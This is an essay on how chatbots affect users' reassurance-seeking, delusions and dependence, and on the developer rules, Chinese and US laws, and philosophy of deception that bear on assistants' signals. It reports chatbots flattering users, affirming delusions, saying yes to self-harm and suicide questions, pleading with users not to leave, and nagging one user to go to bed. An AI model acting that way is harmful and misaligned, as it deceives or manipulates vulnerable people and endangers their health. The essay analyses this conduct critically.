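A chatbot doesn't get irritated, so it can't push anyone away like this, but it also never stops answering. Which of these matters more depends on whether enough reassurance ends the need for it. In obsessive-compulsive disorder it typically doesn't. A patient who fears that he hit a cyclist on the way home feels better when his wife says he didn't, but the doubt soon returns, and he has learned from the brief relief to ask again. Therapists therefore help patients resist asking and teach relatives to stop answering. If the patient asks a chatbot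 instead, it may give him the reassurance his family has agreed to withhold.

That is a prediction from how therapists treat the disorder, and none of the surveys or interviews described here followed such patients. The closest evidence concerns anxious attachment. Neuroscience News describes a questionnaire on relationships with AI, in which people who scored high on attachment anxiety strongly needed emotional reassurance from the AI and feared inadequate replies. People thus seem to bring the habit of seeking reassurance to chatbots. Therapists could test this prediction by looking at patients' chat logs, with their permission. If the chatbot's answers feed the doubt, the gaps between questions should get shorter over the weeks.

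### Delusions that a chatbot doesn't question

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. Friends and relatives seldom argue a person out of one, but they may look alarmed, object, or call a doctor. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose that intensive chatbot use can reinforce delusions in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. Their viewpoint article is based on early clinical observations, so it offers a hypothesis but no estimate of the risk.

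In *You're Not Crazy* (2025), the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and his colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs showed that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and reassured her that she was sane. She had also slept very little and was taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication. Three months later she fell ill again, after stopping the medication, restarting the stimulants and going back to long chatbot sessions. With so many possible causes, nobody can tell how much the chatbot's failure to object contributed to her illness.

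Press accounts are more numerous but usually lack a clinical examination. In August 2025, The New York Times described a Canadian man who spent three weeks convinced, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. He asked many times whether he was deluded, and ChatGPT's answer was no. Eventually he described the theory to Google's Gemini, and Gemini's response rated it very unlikely to be true. The reporters had the full transcript, so ChatGPT's replies are not in dispute, but a newspaper can't make a diagnosis. The case suggests that a second chatbot can provide an objection that the first didn't, if it starts without the long conversation history.

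Neither kind of account can show that chatbots make psychosis more common. Roughly 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. Among 100 million chatbot users, that would be about 25,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of those people would have discussed their beliefs with a chatbot. Researchers would need to follow heavy and light users who are otherwise similar, starting before anyone falls ill, and compare how often each group develops psychosis.

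Chatbots have also failed to object to more immediate dangers. In the Replika posts that Laestadius studied, the app said yes to one user who asked whether to cut themselves and to another who asked whether it would be good to kill themselves. The posts date from 2017 to 2021, before companion apps had today's language models, and on its safety page from 2023, Replika mentions training its models to respond more safely.

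### Attachment, addiction or neither

Researchers often describe strong bonds with chatbots as attachment and heavy use as addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues reviewed 12 studies and found that the evidence doesn't establish either one. Attachment in the strict sense means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, relying on them for the security to explore the world, and suffering when separated from them. Addiction requires more than frequent use, such as losing control over it, neglecting other priorities for it, or continuing despite real harm.

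Users' reports contain some signs of both attachment and addiction. Soulmate's closure caused deep grief, and *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. One of the young Reddit users had a panic attack when they found the site down, and others lost sleep or neglected schoolwork because of their chatbots. But these are different people in different studies. To demonstrate attachment, researchers would have to find all four features in the same people. A Reddit post is not enough to diagnose addiction, which would require a clinical assessment.

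The records of the review's original search didn't survive, its set of studies isn't exhaustive, and it covers work only up to 2025. According to the HBS AI Institute, De Freitas instead argues that attachment theory is the right framework, because companions engage the psychological systems that govern how people give and receive care. The two positions are compatible, since the theory could explain why a companion's plea affects users even if nobody has yet shown that they form a complete attachment to companions.

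Warnings are also easy to mistake for findings. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* counts nine articles that mention a risk of emotional dependence, but an article can mention a risk without measuring it. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) goes further and describes addictive patterns that affect people's daily lives, and it identifies chatbot design as a possible cause.

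People who can't stop using chatbots may need help even if psychologists disagree about what to call the problem. In research described by PsyPost, compulsive users who deleted their apps had mixed results, and willpower alone was often not enough. Those who had used chatbots for escapist role-play did better when they took up drawing or writing fan fiction, which gave them another way to tell the same kinds of stories.

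## What developers' rules and laws require

Partly in response to harms like these, developers have published rules for how their models should treat users, and lawmakers have begun to regulate AI companions. The developers' rules shape what a model writes, but users can't enforce them. Laws carry penalties but mostly cover things other than the replies themselves, such as notices and ways to leave.

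### How Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to behave

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses the document in training but concedes that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to it. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, combines a few hard rules that nobody can override with many defaults that users or businesses can change (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). For example, OpenAI has a default policy against abuse, but the model should generally roast users who ask for it.

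Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's example of a rule that can backfire is always recommending professional help when a conversation turns emotional. A model trained on that rule might learn to protect itself instead of helping the person.

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models not to flatter people. Amanda Askell of Anthropic told Axios, in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), that saying something hard to hear can be "a way of exemplifying care for the person". Anthropic's constitution also rules out white lies, such as praising a present you dislike, though playing a part in a story the user has set up doesn't count as lying. This is stricter than the standard at dinner, where Goffman would expect some lip service. In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the rule against sycophancy was a default that users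 could change, so they could ask for only praise. Users can ask Claude for a gentler or blunter tone, but not for sincere praise that it has no grounds to give.

Anthropic's test for reliance on Claude is whether the person would approve of it on reflection. Someone who wants working code, for example, may be happy never to learn how to write it. If the woman who lost the promotion comes for comfort, Claude may give it while showing that it cares whether she has other people to turn to. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on real-world ties that discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally dependent. Neither company sets a number of hours or retellings after which the model should respond differently, so the model has to judge how to respond when she describes the lost promotion for the fifth time.

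The companies differ more over the model's own states. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reports that Anthropic considers it possible that Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status. The constitution therefore lets Claude set boundaries when it finds an exchange distressing or a user keeps insulting it. If Claude has something like emotions, Anthropic would rather it expressed them in suitable settings than hid them, though it also expects Claude to be as poised as a good professional. OpenAI tells its models not to claim confidently that they are or aren't conscious. So Claude is allowed to tell an abusive user that it finds the conversation unpleasant, while a model following OpenAI's rule would treat its own feelings as an open question.

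Models that are allowed to push back or end a conversation don't necessarily do so. In Mehta's tests, Claude never ended a conversation over insults alone, and Anthropic's study found that it pushed back in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* argues that language models still tend to affirm users and avoid "the friction that a human interlocutor would provide". The training described at the start, in which raters reward agreeable replies, may conflict with the written rules.

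### China's ban on excessive catering

China has gone furthest in regulating the replies themselves. In April 2026, five government agencies issued measures on "human-like interaction services", which took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所) has published a full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, customer service and question answering, unless these involve such interaction.

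It isn't clear how that applies to a general assistant. The woman may open it for help with an email and return every night to talk about the promotion. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told two reporters that people understand "emotional" differently and that the boundary is vague. Their article, *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (宋 and 温, 2026), reports that Doubao and Qwen, two popular Chinese assistants, closed the feature that let users build their own characters on the day the measures took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao had dropped a similar feature two weeks earlier. Xue attributes these closures mainly to the cost of complying and uncertainty about the risks.

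Article 8 forbids providers from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Han Kun, explains the reasoning that an AI that is always patient and positive may change what people expect of each other and weaken their social skills. This resembles Compton and Nagendran's argument and the worry that the woman's friend will begin to seem grudging.

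In City-Yuwa's translation, the article seems to prohibit catering to users only when it induces dependence and harms their relationships. If regulators read it that way, flattery alone is not a violation, and they would have to show damage, which is difficult. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their social lives but spent as much time with other people, so both a regulator and the company could cite the trial in their favor.

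Companies also need to know how much catering is excessive. *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报), argues that technical standards should translate such phrases into measurable limits. One possible test would use the Reddit conflicts from Cheng and colleagues and cap how often a model may side with someone the forum's readers judged to be in the wrong. But the article also notes that the effect of emotional replies depends on how strong, frequent and well timed they are, so a model could pass a test of single replies and still weaken someone's judgement over a year. A better test would follow simulated users through many conversations, but it would cost more, and its results would depend on how realistic those users are.

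### Leaving, and being told the time

Article 8 also bans emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Under Article 19, when a user asks to leave by closing a window or by saying or typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation.

That would seem to cover all five replies that De Freitas and his colleagues used to keep people chatting, including the promise of one more thing, which companies had little commercial reason to give up. It is unclear whether "I think I'll log off now" counts as a request to leave. If only a menu command or a fixed keyword counts, a companion could keep pleading with users who say goodbye in their own words, as people usually do. Another article in Legal Daily (法治日报), *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026), takes the broader view that once users express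 a wish to stop, the system must respond at once and apply no emotional pressure.

Article 18 of the measures requires providers to remind all users of the services covered to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this reminder among the duties towards users who show signs of excessive dependence. In the full translation, however, dependence is the condition for a separate duty, which is to show a prominent notice that an AI generated the content. The reminder is in its own sentence, without that condition. 钟 (2026), in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, an article from the overseas edition of the People's Daily, describes the reminder in the same way.

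According to Mayer Brown (2026), the draft would have required providers to prompt users to take a break after two hours, while the final version only requires them to draw attention to the time. A user who chats for five hours without stopping will get reminders after the second and fourth hours, and can ignore both. Chatting for 90 minutes every night won't trigger any reminders, though it adds up to ten and a half hours a week.

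Two other provisions come closer to what a friend would do. If a user is in extreme distress, the provider must offer calming words and encourage them to seek help. If the user's life is clearly at risk, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact, as a friend who heard talk of suicide might. This second duty brings another person into a conversation that would otherwise stay private. It depends on the system detecting the danger, and a false alarm could discourage users from confiding.

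For minors, the measures ban virtual partners and relatives, and they require providers to offer a mode with optional time limits. Zhong's article reports that some platforms go further and don't let minors log in between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Of all these rules, this is the closest to a friend ending a conversation by going home, but the platforms chose the hours themselves, and adults have no such cutoff.

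董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for using too simple a standard to decide who is vulnerable, and propose taking people's mental state into account. This would matter for an adult with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks a chatbot for reassurance thirty times a day, because protections based on age don't cover him. But a provider would have to infer his condition from his messages or ask him whether he has a diagnosis, and many patients would object to either.

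If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, authorities can order it to stop the service and fine it up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). The maximum fine doubles when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. These fines are modest, so the order to stop is the greater threat to a large company. Xue thinks it is still unknown how well the time limits and alerts will work.

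### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that respond like a person, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer-service bots and most video game characters. A general assistant could qualify, because the definition depends on what a system can do and not only on how the company markets it.

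If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the law requires the operator to disclose that it is an AI. The operator must also give users it knows to be minors a notice at least every three hours. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes this notice as a reminder that they are speaking to an AI, but it must also suggest a break. The law does not require recurring reminders for adults. Operators must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, and people harmed by a violation can sue.

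New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers users of all ages. An operator must tell users that they aren't communicating with a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice is required at most once a day. The operator doesn't have to suggest a break. The law defines a companion more narrowly than California's does, as a system that remembers earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. An assistant that only answers what the woman types might not qualify, however often she returns. The state can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation, about as much as the usual maximum fine in China for a whole case.

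辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the American laws with the Chinese draft. In her view, American lawmakers treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide how close to get to it, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese regulators regard users as vulnerable and want to protect their relationships with other people. New York's notices don't fully fit this contrast, since they go to everyone, not only people in crisis. But neither state's law forbids a companion to flatter its users, and neither follows China in banning pleas for them to stay.

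### The rules sorted by signal

| Rules | Limit on availability | Candour | Feigned need or pressure to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | No fixed limit; Claude may set boundaries with abusive users | No flattery or white lies; no denying that it is an AI to someone who sincerely asks | No exploiting emotions against the user's interests |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No fixed limit | No sycophancy by default | Discourages language that fosters isolation or dependence |
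| China's measures | Optional time limits for minors; reminder of the time every two hours for everyone | Notice that the user is talking to an AI; no excessive catering | Bans emotional manipulation and obstructing exit |
| California's SB 243 | Suggested break every three hours for known minors | Notice where a user could be misled; recurring notice for known minors | No specific ban |
| New York's law | None | Notice at the start and every three hours | No specific ban |

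None of these rules requires an assistant to show fatigue or awkwardness. China and California address availability mainly through reminders, which leave the user free to continue, and the other three set no fixed limit. Candour appears in every row, but in the two state laws it means being truthful about what the chatbot is. Only the developers' documents call for candour about what the user has said or done, the kind the friend offered when she mentioned the other candidate's six extra years. China's measures restrict agreement without requiring an objection, so a chatbot could comply by staying neutral.

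Legislators may have good reason to stop there. An inspector can check whether a notice appeared after three hours, but would have to judge a user's quarrel to decide whether the chatbot should have taken the other person's side. Few people would want a government to make that judgement whenever someone talks to a chatbot about their marriage or their manager.

### Whether to keep saying that it is a machine

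UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius, who had earlier studied posts by Replika users, and a colleague. They argue that regular reminders that a chatbot isn't a person may not work, and may deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. A notice every three hours does little to help someone who has no one else to talk to.

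Many users already know that they are talking to software, so the notice doesn't correct a mistake. The woman whose AI companion threatened to kill himself was frightened even though she knew he wasn't real, and teenagers on Reddit felt guilty about chatbots they knew to be software. Others confide in a chatbot because no person is listening.

Han Kun's lawyers argue the opposite, that people become much less likely to depend on an AI when they clearly know it is one, but they offer no evidence. Experiments by Rubin and colleagues give this view some indirect support, because participants found the same words less supportive when they believed an AI had written them. A notice might weaken attachment in the same way. But this result also supports the critics, since the notice would work by making the AI's words less comforting, and people with no other source of comfort would lose the most.

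Laestadius and her colleague accept that reminders can help in some contexts if companies word and time them carefully. A notice is most clearly useful when someone is mistaken about what they are talking to, like the patient who believed she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot, though a pop-up may well not dispel a delusion. A notice would have done little for the Canadian who thought he had made a mathematical discovery, because he knew that ChatGPT was an AI and needed to hear that his theory was wrong.

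Timing is a particular difficulty for the Chinese rule because it directs the notice at users who show signs of dependence, many of whom are probably the isolated people the critics worry about. The two-hour reminder avoids this objection because it is about time rather than the relationship. Researchers could compare the two by randomly giving companion users a notice about the time, a notice that they are talking to an AI, or neither. They would need to report results separately for people with few friends, since harm to this group could be hidden in an average if everyone else benefited.

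## Which signals an assistant can give honestly

Laws and company rules forbid machines from making some of the worst pleas, but they don't settle what an assistant should say when the woman brings up the promotion for the fifth time. A friend might yawn or object. An assistant could imitate either response, but it may not be able to give both honestly. Philosophers have drawn several distinctions that help here, mostly in work on robots, advertisers and manipulative acquaintances.

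### Deception about the world, about feelings and about hidden abilities

*Robot Betrayal* (Danaher, 2020) sets three conditions for deception by a robot. The robot sends a signal, the signal violates what people normally expect of such signals (usually because it is false or misleading), and this serves a further purpose, the robot's own or someone else's. The robot doesn't have to intend anything in the human sense, so the definition can be applied without settling the disputed question of whether machines have intentions.

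Danaher distinguishes deceptive signals by what they are about. In external state deception, the signal is about the world outside the robot, as when a medical robot misleads a patient about their health to sell treatment. In superficial state deception, the robot suggests that it has an ability or inner state that it lacks. In hidden state deception, the robot conceals an ability or inner state that it has. Danaher's example is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording.

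If a chatbot calls a clumsy draft "perfect", it misleads the user about the draft. If it says it is exhausted, it probably misleads the user about itself. If it promises to keep a secret while the company stores the conversation, it conceals what the system can do.

Danaher considers concealment the most serious, because a companion invites the trust people give to friends. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Avishai Margalit between thin relations, such as buying something in a shop, and thick ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. In Danaher's view, a company that sells a robot as a friend can't escape those duties by pointing out that it is only a robot. He calls it betrayal if the robot secretly works against its user. A companion app that pleads with users at every goodbye in order to raise its usage figures would arguably be an example.

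### Turkle's case against pretended feeling

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT, has studied talking toys, robots and chatbots for decades, and she objects most to the pretence of feeling. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, she describes demonstrating ChatGPT's voice mode at her college reunion in 2024. Seventy-one of her classmates had died in the previous five years, and she told the chatbot she was finding the event hard. It answered so sympathetically that even she was taken aback. She spent the rest of her talk arguing that chatbots can't know or hear anyone, but in the following days her classmates asked her to help them install it.

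Turkle argues that a person who listens to someone's troubles has something at stake. The listener can feel pain, has a life that includes the speaker, and makes a commitment by staying. None of this is true of a chatbot, so Turkle calls its sympathy "pretend empathy". Interviewed by Laine Perfas (2026) in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, she calls the first person the "original sin of chatbots", because "I" suggests that someone is there who could care.

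Turkle's own research nevertheless showed that many people find pretended empathy fairly satisfying, according to Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024). Cooperman's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) reports another reply, from Turkle's latest book, in which designers say that chatbots don't burn out as therapists and carers do. These are good reasons to think that chatbots can comfort people, but they don't refute the charge of pretence, since a false statement can also be comforting.

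Danaher has a better reply, which he calls ethical behaviourism. He knows he loves his partner because he feels it, but she can only go by what he says and does. If consistent behaviour justifies her belief in his love, he argues, it should also justify believing in a robot's. Looking inside the head wouldn't settle the matter, because some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave more or less like everyone else, and nobody concludes their feelings are fake. Danaher claims only that behaviour is the best evidence of feelings, not that feelings are nothing but behaviour. On this view, a robot that acts affectionately in every respect doesn't deceive anyone merely by being a robot.

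Danaher's standard is demanding because the behaviour has to be complete and consistent. Painted eyes give nobody a reason to think a robot can see. The robot would have to follow people with its gaze, describe their clothes and so on. A tired person slows down, makes mistakes and recovers after sleep. A chatbot that complains of exhaustion and then writes 800 polished words in a few seconds is not behaving consistently, so Danaher's theory supports its claim no more than Turkle's does.

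Sympathy is harder to judge. A chatbot could say kind and fitting things for months, but models learn from human writing that is full of sympathy, so it would produce similar sentences whether or not it felt anything. A dog doesn't learn to whimper by copying descriptions of pain, so its whimper is better evidence of pain than the same sound, or a sentence, from a machine built to imitate people. This weakens Danaher's reply for chatbots in particular.

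Turkle's argument poses a problem for anyone who wants to make assistants less accommodating. If "I'm tired" is a pretence, so is "I'm so sorry you're going through this", so an honest assistant would need to tone down its displays of care as well as avoid displays of weariness. It could still say "that sounds painful", which is about the user's situation. It could also use the first person to report what it did, as in "I found two errors", rather than to claim a feeling, as in "I missed you".

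### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

An assistant can manipulate people even with true signals. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Manipulation can cost people money, but they argue that the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to direct their own life. If an assistant detected that a user felt lonely around midnight and timed its subscription offers to match, it would fit this definition even if the offers were entirely accurate.

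Some manipulation is open, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, gives the example of a teenager nagging a parent for a new phone. The parent knows what the teenager wants and how he is trying to get it. The same is often true of guilt trips.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. For instance, a belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulation in this sense doesn't require secrecy. If a companion makes a user feel guilty for logging off but isn't hurt, the guilt doesn't suit the situation, and the companion has manipulated the user.

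Nagging and sulking seem to work by pressure instead. They make it unpleasant, but not impossible, to refuse. In 2025, Noggle proposed that trickery and pressure both lead people into mistakes. Trickery gives them a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. Philosophers haven't agreed on this or any other definition of manipulation, but most recognise both kinds of case.

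With machines, it is also unclear who is doing the manipulating. Suppose a company has software try out hundreds of farewell messages and select whichever keeps users in the conversation longest. The software might settle on messages that make users feel guilty, although nobody at the company chose them. One answer in the encyclopedia is that this still counts as manipulation if the designers didn't take enough care to prevent it. Otherwise a company could avoid responsibility by not looking at what its software had learned.

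### Four questions

These theories suggest four questions to ask about any signal an assistant might give:

1. Is it true of the system? This comes from Danaher's account of deception.
2. Does it give the user a reason that they can assess? Trickery gives people bad reasons, and pressure works without convincing them.
3. Whose interest does it serve? Danaher names this question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who writes love letters for the handsome Christian, so that Roxane falls in love with a man who doesn't really exist. A user who reads "don't go yet" has similar grounds to wonder who is behind the words.
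4. Would it still work if someone explained it to the user? If not, it probably relies on hidden influence.

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. Nagging, for example, works even when everyone understands it. A true statement can also mislead, and Danaher calls distracting someone with an irrelevant truth "paltering". Suppose a company's servers are overloaded, and to reduce the load its assistant starts telling people that late screen use can disturb their sleep. The statement may be true and even useful, but users who learned the reason for it would rightly feel used.

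### Disapproval as a judgement and as a display of hurt

"This message will hurt her" is a prediction about another person, so an assistant can make it without having feelings. The user can compare the prediction with what he knows about her and reject it if it seems wrong. It would be more useful if the assistant explained which words are hurtful. The assistant should usually say "is likely to hurt her", since it knows her only through his account.

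If an assistant responds to a user's draft message with "It hurts me that you would write that," the user can't check the claim or learn anything from it about the person who will receive the message. The claim also pressures him to change the message for the assistant's sake.

The pressure would remain even if the hurt were real. The encyclopedia describes a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice but takes it to stay on good terms with him. The doctor may be sincere, but the medical ethicists who devised the case still count this as manipulation. The woman's friend also applied some pressure by speaking a little sharply, but she gave a reason too, and an assistant could give that reason without the sharpness.

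An assistant's judgement is sincere only if it would give the same one when someone else asked. Models that validate both sides of a moral conflict, depending on who describes it, fail this test. Suppose a model is given both people's accounts of 100 quarrels, in separate conversations, and only one person is right in each quarrel. In 60 quarrels it favours the same person both times, and in the other 40 it tells both people they were right. At most 100 of its 140 "you were right" verdicts can be correct, or about 71%. Users who see only their own verdict can't tell whether the other person was also told they were right, but developers could compare the verdicts given to both sides before releasing a model.

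Some evasions are harmless between friends. Danaher repeats an example from the philosophers Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, in which someone asks what you thought of their poem and you say they must have put a lot of work into it. That reply avoids conflict without quite lying. But if a user asks an assistant whether to send the poem to a publisher, the same reply withholds the judgment they asked for.

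### Limits, tiredness and hesitation

A limit on availability is honest if it is real and the company announces it. "This service closes at midnight and reopens at six" would be true even though the company chose those hours, as a shop does. "I have an early shift" would be false, because it invents a life for the assistant. A companion that goes silent for an hour to make someone miss it is also dishonest, because nothing has kept it away.

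Like a message cap, a closing time doesn't depend on what anyone has said, so its purpose matters more. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the word "sludge" for obstacles that make something harder than necessary in order to discourage it, and a closing time could be sludge. If the midnight notice advertises a more expensive plan without a closing time, it is hard to believe that the company set the limit to protect users' sleep.

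Assistants tend to do their tasks less well in long conversations, which partly resembles human tiredness. An assistant could say that a conversation has become very long and that it is more likely to miss something from the beginning. The developer would have to measure how much that model's performance declines at that length. If errors had risen only from 4% to 5%, the warning would be accurate but a poor reason to stop. An honest assistant would also mention that the user can start a new conversation with a short summary. That solves the technical problem and lets the user carry on, so the warning does more to protect the quality of the work than to restrain the user.

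It also wouldn't help with the promotion if the woman opens a new chat every night. Her friend was tired of the subject as well as the late hour. An assistant with memory could instead honestly mention the repetition, ask whether the conversations were helping, and let her draw her own conclusion.

Where a person might show awkwardness, an assistant can state its doubt in words, without a scripted "um". Suppose a user wants the assistant to agree that her boyfriend never loved her. It could answer that it doesn't know how to judge this from three of his text messages. She can check how little evidence she has supplied, and she may notice that it doesn't establish her conclusion. Such doubt is informative only if the assistant is wrong more often when it expresses doubt than when it sounds confident.

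### A ninth redraft at two in the morning

A man has spent the evening on a message asking his former partner to meet him, and at 2 a.m. he asks an assistant for a ninth version. In the previous four, the assistant changed "I miss you" to "I've missed you", moved a sentence and then moved it back.

| Possible response | True of the system? | A reason he can assess? | Whose interest? | Works if explained? |
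|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm tired" | Not known to be, and its speed suggests otherwise | No | Perhaps his | Probably not |
| "The last four changes altered nothing" | Yes, if the drafts bear it out | Yes | His | Yes |
| A forced stop | Yes, if it is an announced rule | Only if a reason comes with it | Depends on who set it and why | Yes |
| A ninth draft without comment | Makes no claim | No | Serves his request, perhaps not his aim | Nothing to explain |

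If the assistant said "I'm tired," the man might well go to bed. Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* reports that the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote of feeling uncomfortable about trying Claude's patience with too many questions, even though Claude hadn't complained. But the man would be stopping to spare a machine that probably didn't need it, and he would learn nothing about his message. If he later found out that the assistant hadn't been tired, he would also have reason to doubt it when it told him that a message read well.

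He can check the remark about the last four changes by comparing the fourth and eighth versions. The remark needs more careful wording, because a few words did change. The assistant could say that all of these versions ask her for the same thing in nearly the same way. If he still wants a ninth, the assistant should write it. Repeating the remark after every request would nag him, much as Claude did when it told a user three times to go to bed.

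The remark could also miss the point. He may keep editing because he can't decide whether to send the message, rather than to improve it. In that case, asking him whether he has decided would help more.

A forced stop is risky because someone who has asked for eight versions of a message may send the eighth when he can't get a ninth. A friend who was leaving could say "don't send it tonight". A service that closes on him should save the draft and perhaps suggest looking at it again in the morning.

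Whether silent compliance is neutral depends on what the assistant has said before. A typist who retypes a letter nine times deceives nobody, because nobody expects a typist's opinion. But if the assistant has called each new version of a user's draft "stronger", the user will assume the ninth is an improvement too, even if the assistant says nothing about it. Flattering the user about the draft would then be external state deception, even though the assistant had made no claim about itself.

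The former partner also has an interest in what happens. If she has asked him not to contact her, the assistant should have raised that before writing the first draft. Otherwise, even a truthful discussion of the wording could help him ignore her wishes. An assistant judging whose interest a signal serves therefore has to consider people outside the conversation, who can't object for themselves.

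The remark about the drafts is the most honest of the four responses, but it may not be the most effective. To test this, researchers could randomly assign the responses to volunteers who are editing difficult personal messages. They could record who sends the message that night, then ask everyone a week later whether they are glad of what they did.

### True signals that are still paternalistic

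An assistant can be paternalistic, interfering with people's choices for their own good, without saying anything false. It could tell a man drafting a message late at night what time it is, how many drafts he has asked for, or that people sometimes regret messages they send at night. If it chooses the fact most likely to make him stop, it is steering him.

Surgeons face a similar choice. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die. A surgeon has to state the odds one way or the other, so some influence is unavoidable. The encyclopedia's reply to this defence is that passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

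Good intentions don't fully answer the objection either. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Many people would think he did the right thing on balance, but it would have been better to find a way to help her openly. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that even someone who manipulates you towards your own goal is imposing an end on you, because they don't leave you free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

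An assistant can reduce the problem by keeping to what the person asked for. The man wanted a better message, so the assistant's job includes telling him whether the changes improve it, but not commenting on his bedtime unless he brought it up. If he had said at nine o'clock, "Don't let me send anything tonight", the assistant could remind him of that at two. This would openly help him keep to his own decision, though he could still change his mind.

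An assistant can also go wrong by never commenting. The philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, in which someone influences others too much or in the wrong way. The opposite vice is to influence them too little, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home. An assistant that wrote nine, 19 or 90 versions without comment would be influencing the user too little, however respectful it seemed.

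### Simulation by consent

Suppose the man instead asks the assistant to play his former partner so he can practise what to say. He reads out his message, and the character replies that it makes her feel cornered. The assistant isn't hurt, but it hasn't deceived him, because he set up the scene. The encyclopedia makes a similar allowance for plays that work on the audience's emotions and for misdirection in games. *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) uses stage magic to analyse the illusions that machines create. People who go to a magic show know they will see tricks.

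When an assistant plays a woman so that a man can rehearse a conversation with her, it should react as the real woman might, but it has only his description of her. Kamoi and colleagues found that models simulate people as too cooperative, and that one model overdid the conflict when asked for more of it. A character who forgives him after two sentences could leave him less prepared than if he hadn't practised. The assistant should therefore tell him, once the scene is over, that her reaction was a guess.

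People might also consent to simulated tiredness outside a scene. A user who knows she has trouble stopping could ask the assistant to act sleepy after an hour. She would know the sleepiness was simulated, but it might still affect her. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary at MIT knew how his simple chatbot ELIZA worked, but she still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

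The secretary's reaction also shows why consent needs limits. If people respond to a simulation even when they know it is one, knowing doesn't fully protect them, as the woman whose AI boyfriend threatened suicide found. Users should therefore agree to a particular kind of scene and be able to end it with a word, after which the character should stop expressing feelings. A character that begs them to stay goes beyond what they agreed to. For users who never stop, it would be simpler to try a plain reminder first, such as "You asked me to tell you when an hour had passed," which might work as well without any pretense.

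### Claiming and denying feelings

An AI's claim to be hurt may be false, and so may its claim to feel nothing. In Danaher's terms, a system without feelings that says "I'm hurt" commits superficial state deception, while one that has feelings and denies them commits hidden state deception. Danaher worries more about hidden state deception, mainly because it lets robots betray their users. If an AI wrongly denied having feelings, though, the harm would fall largely on the AI.

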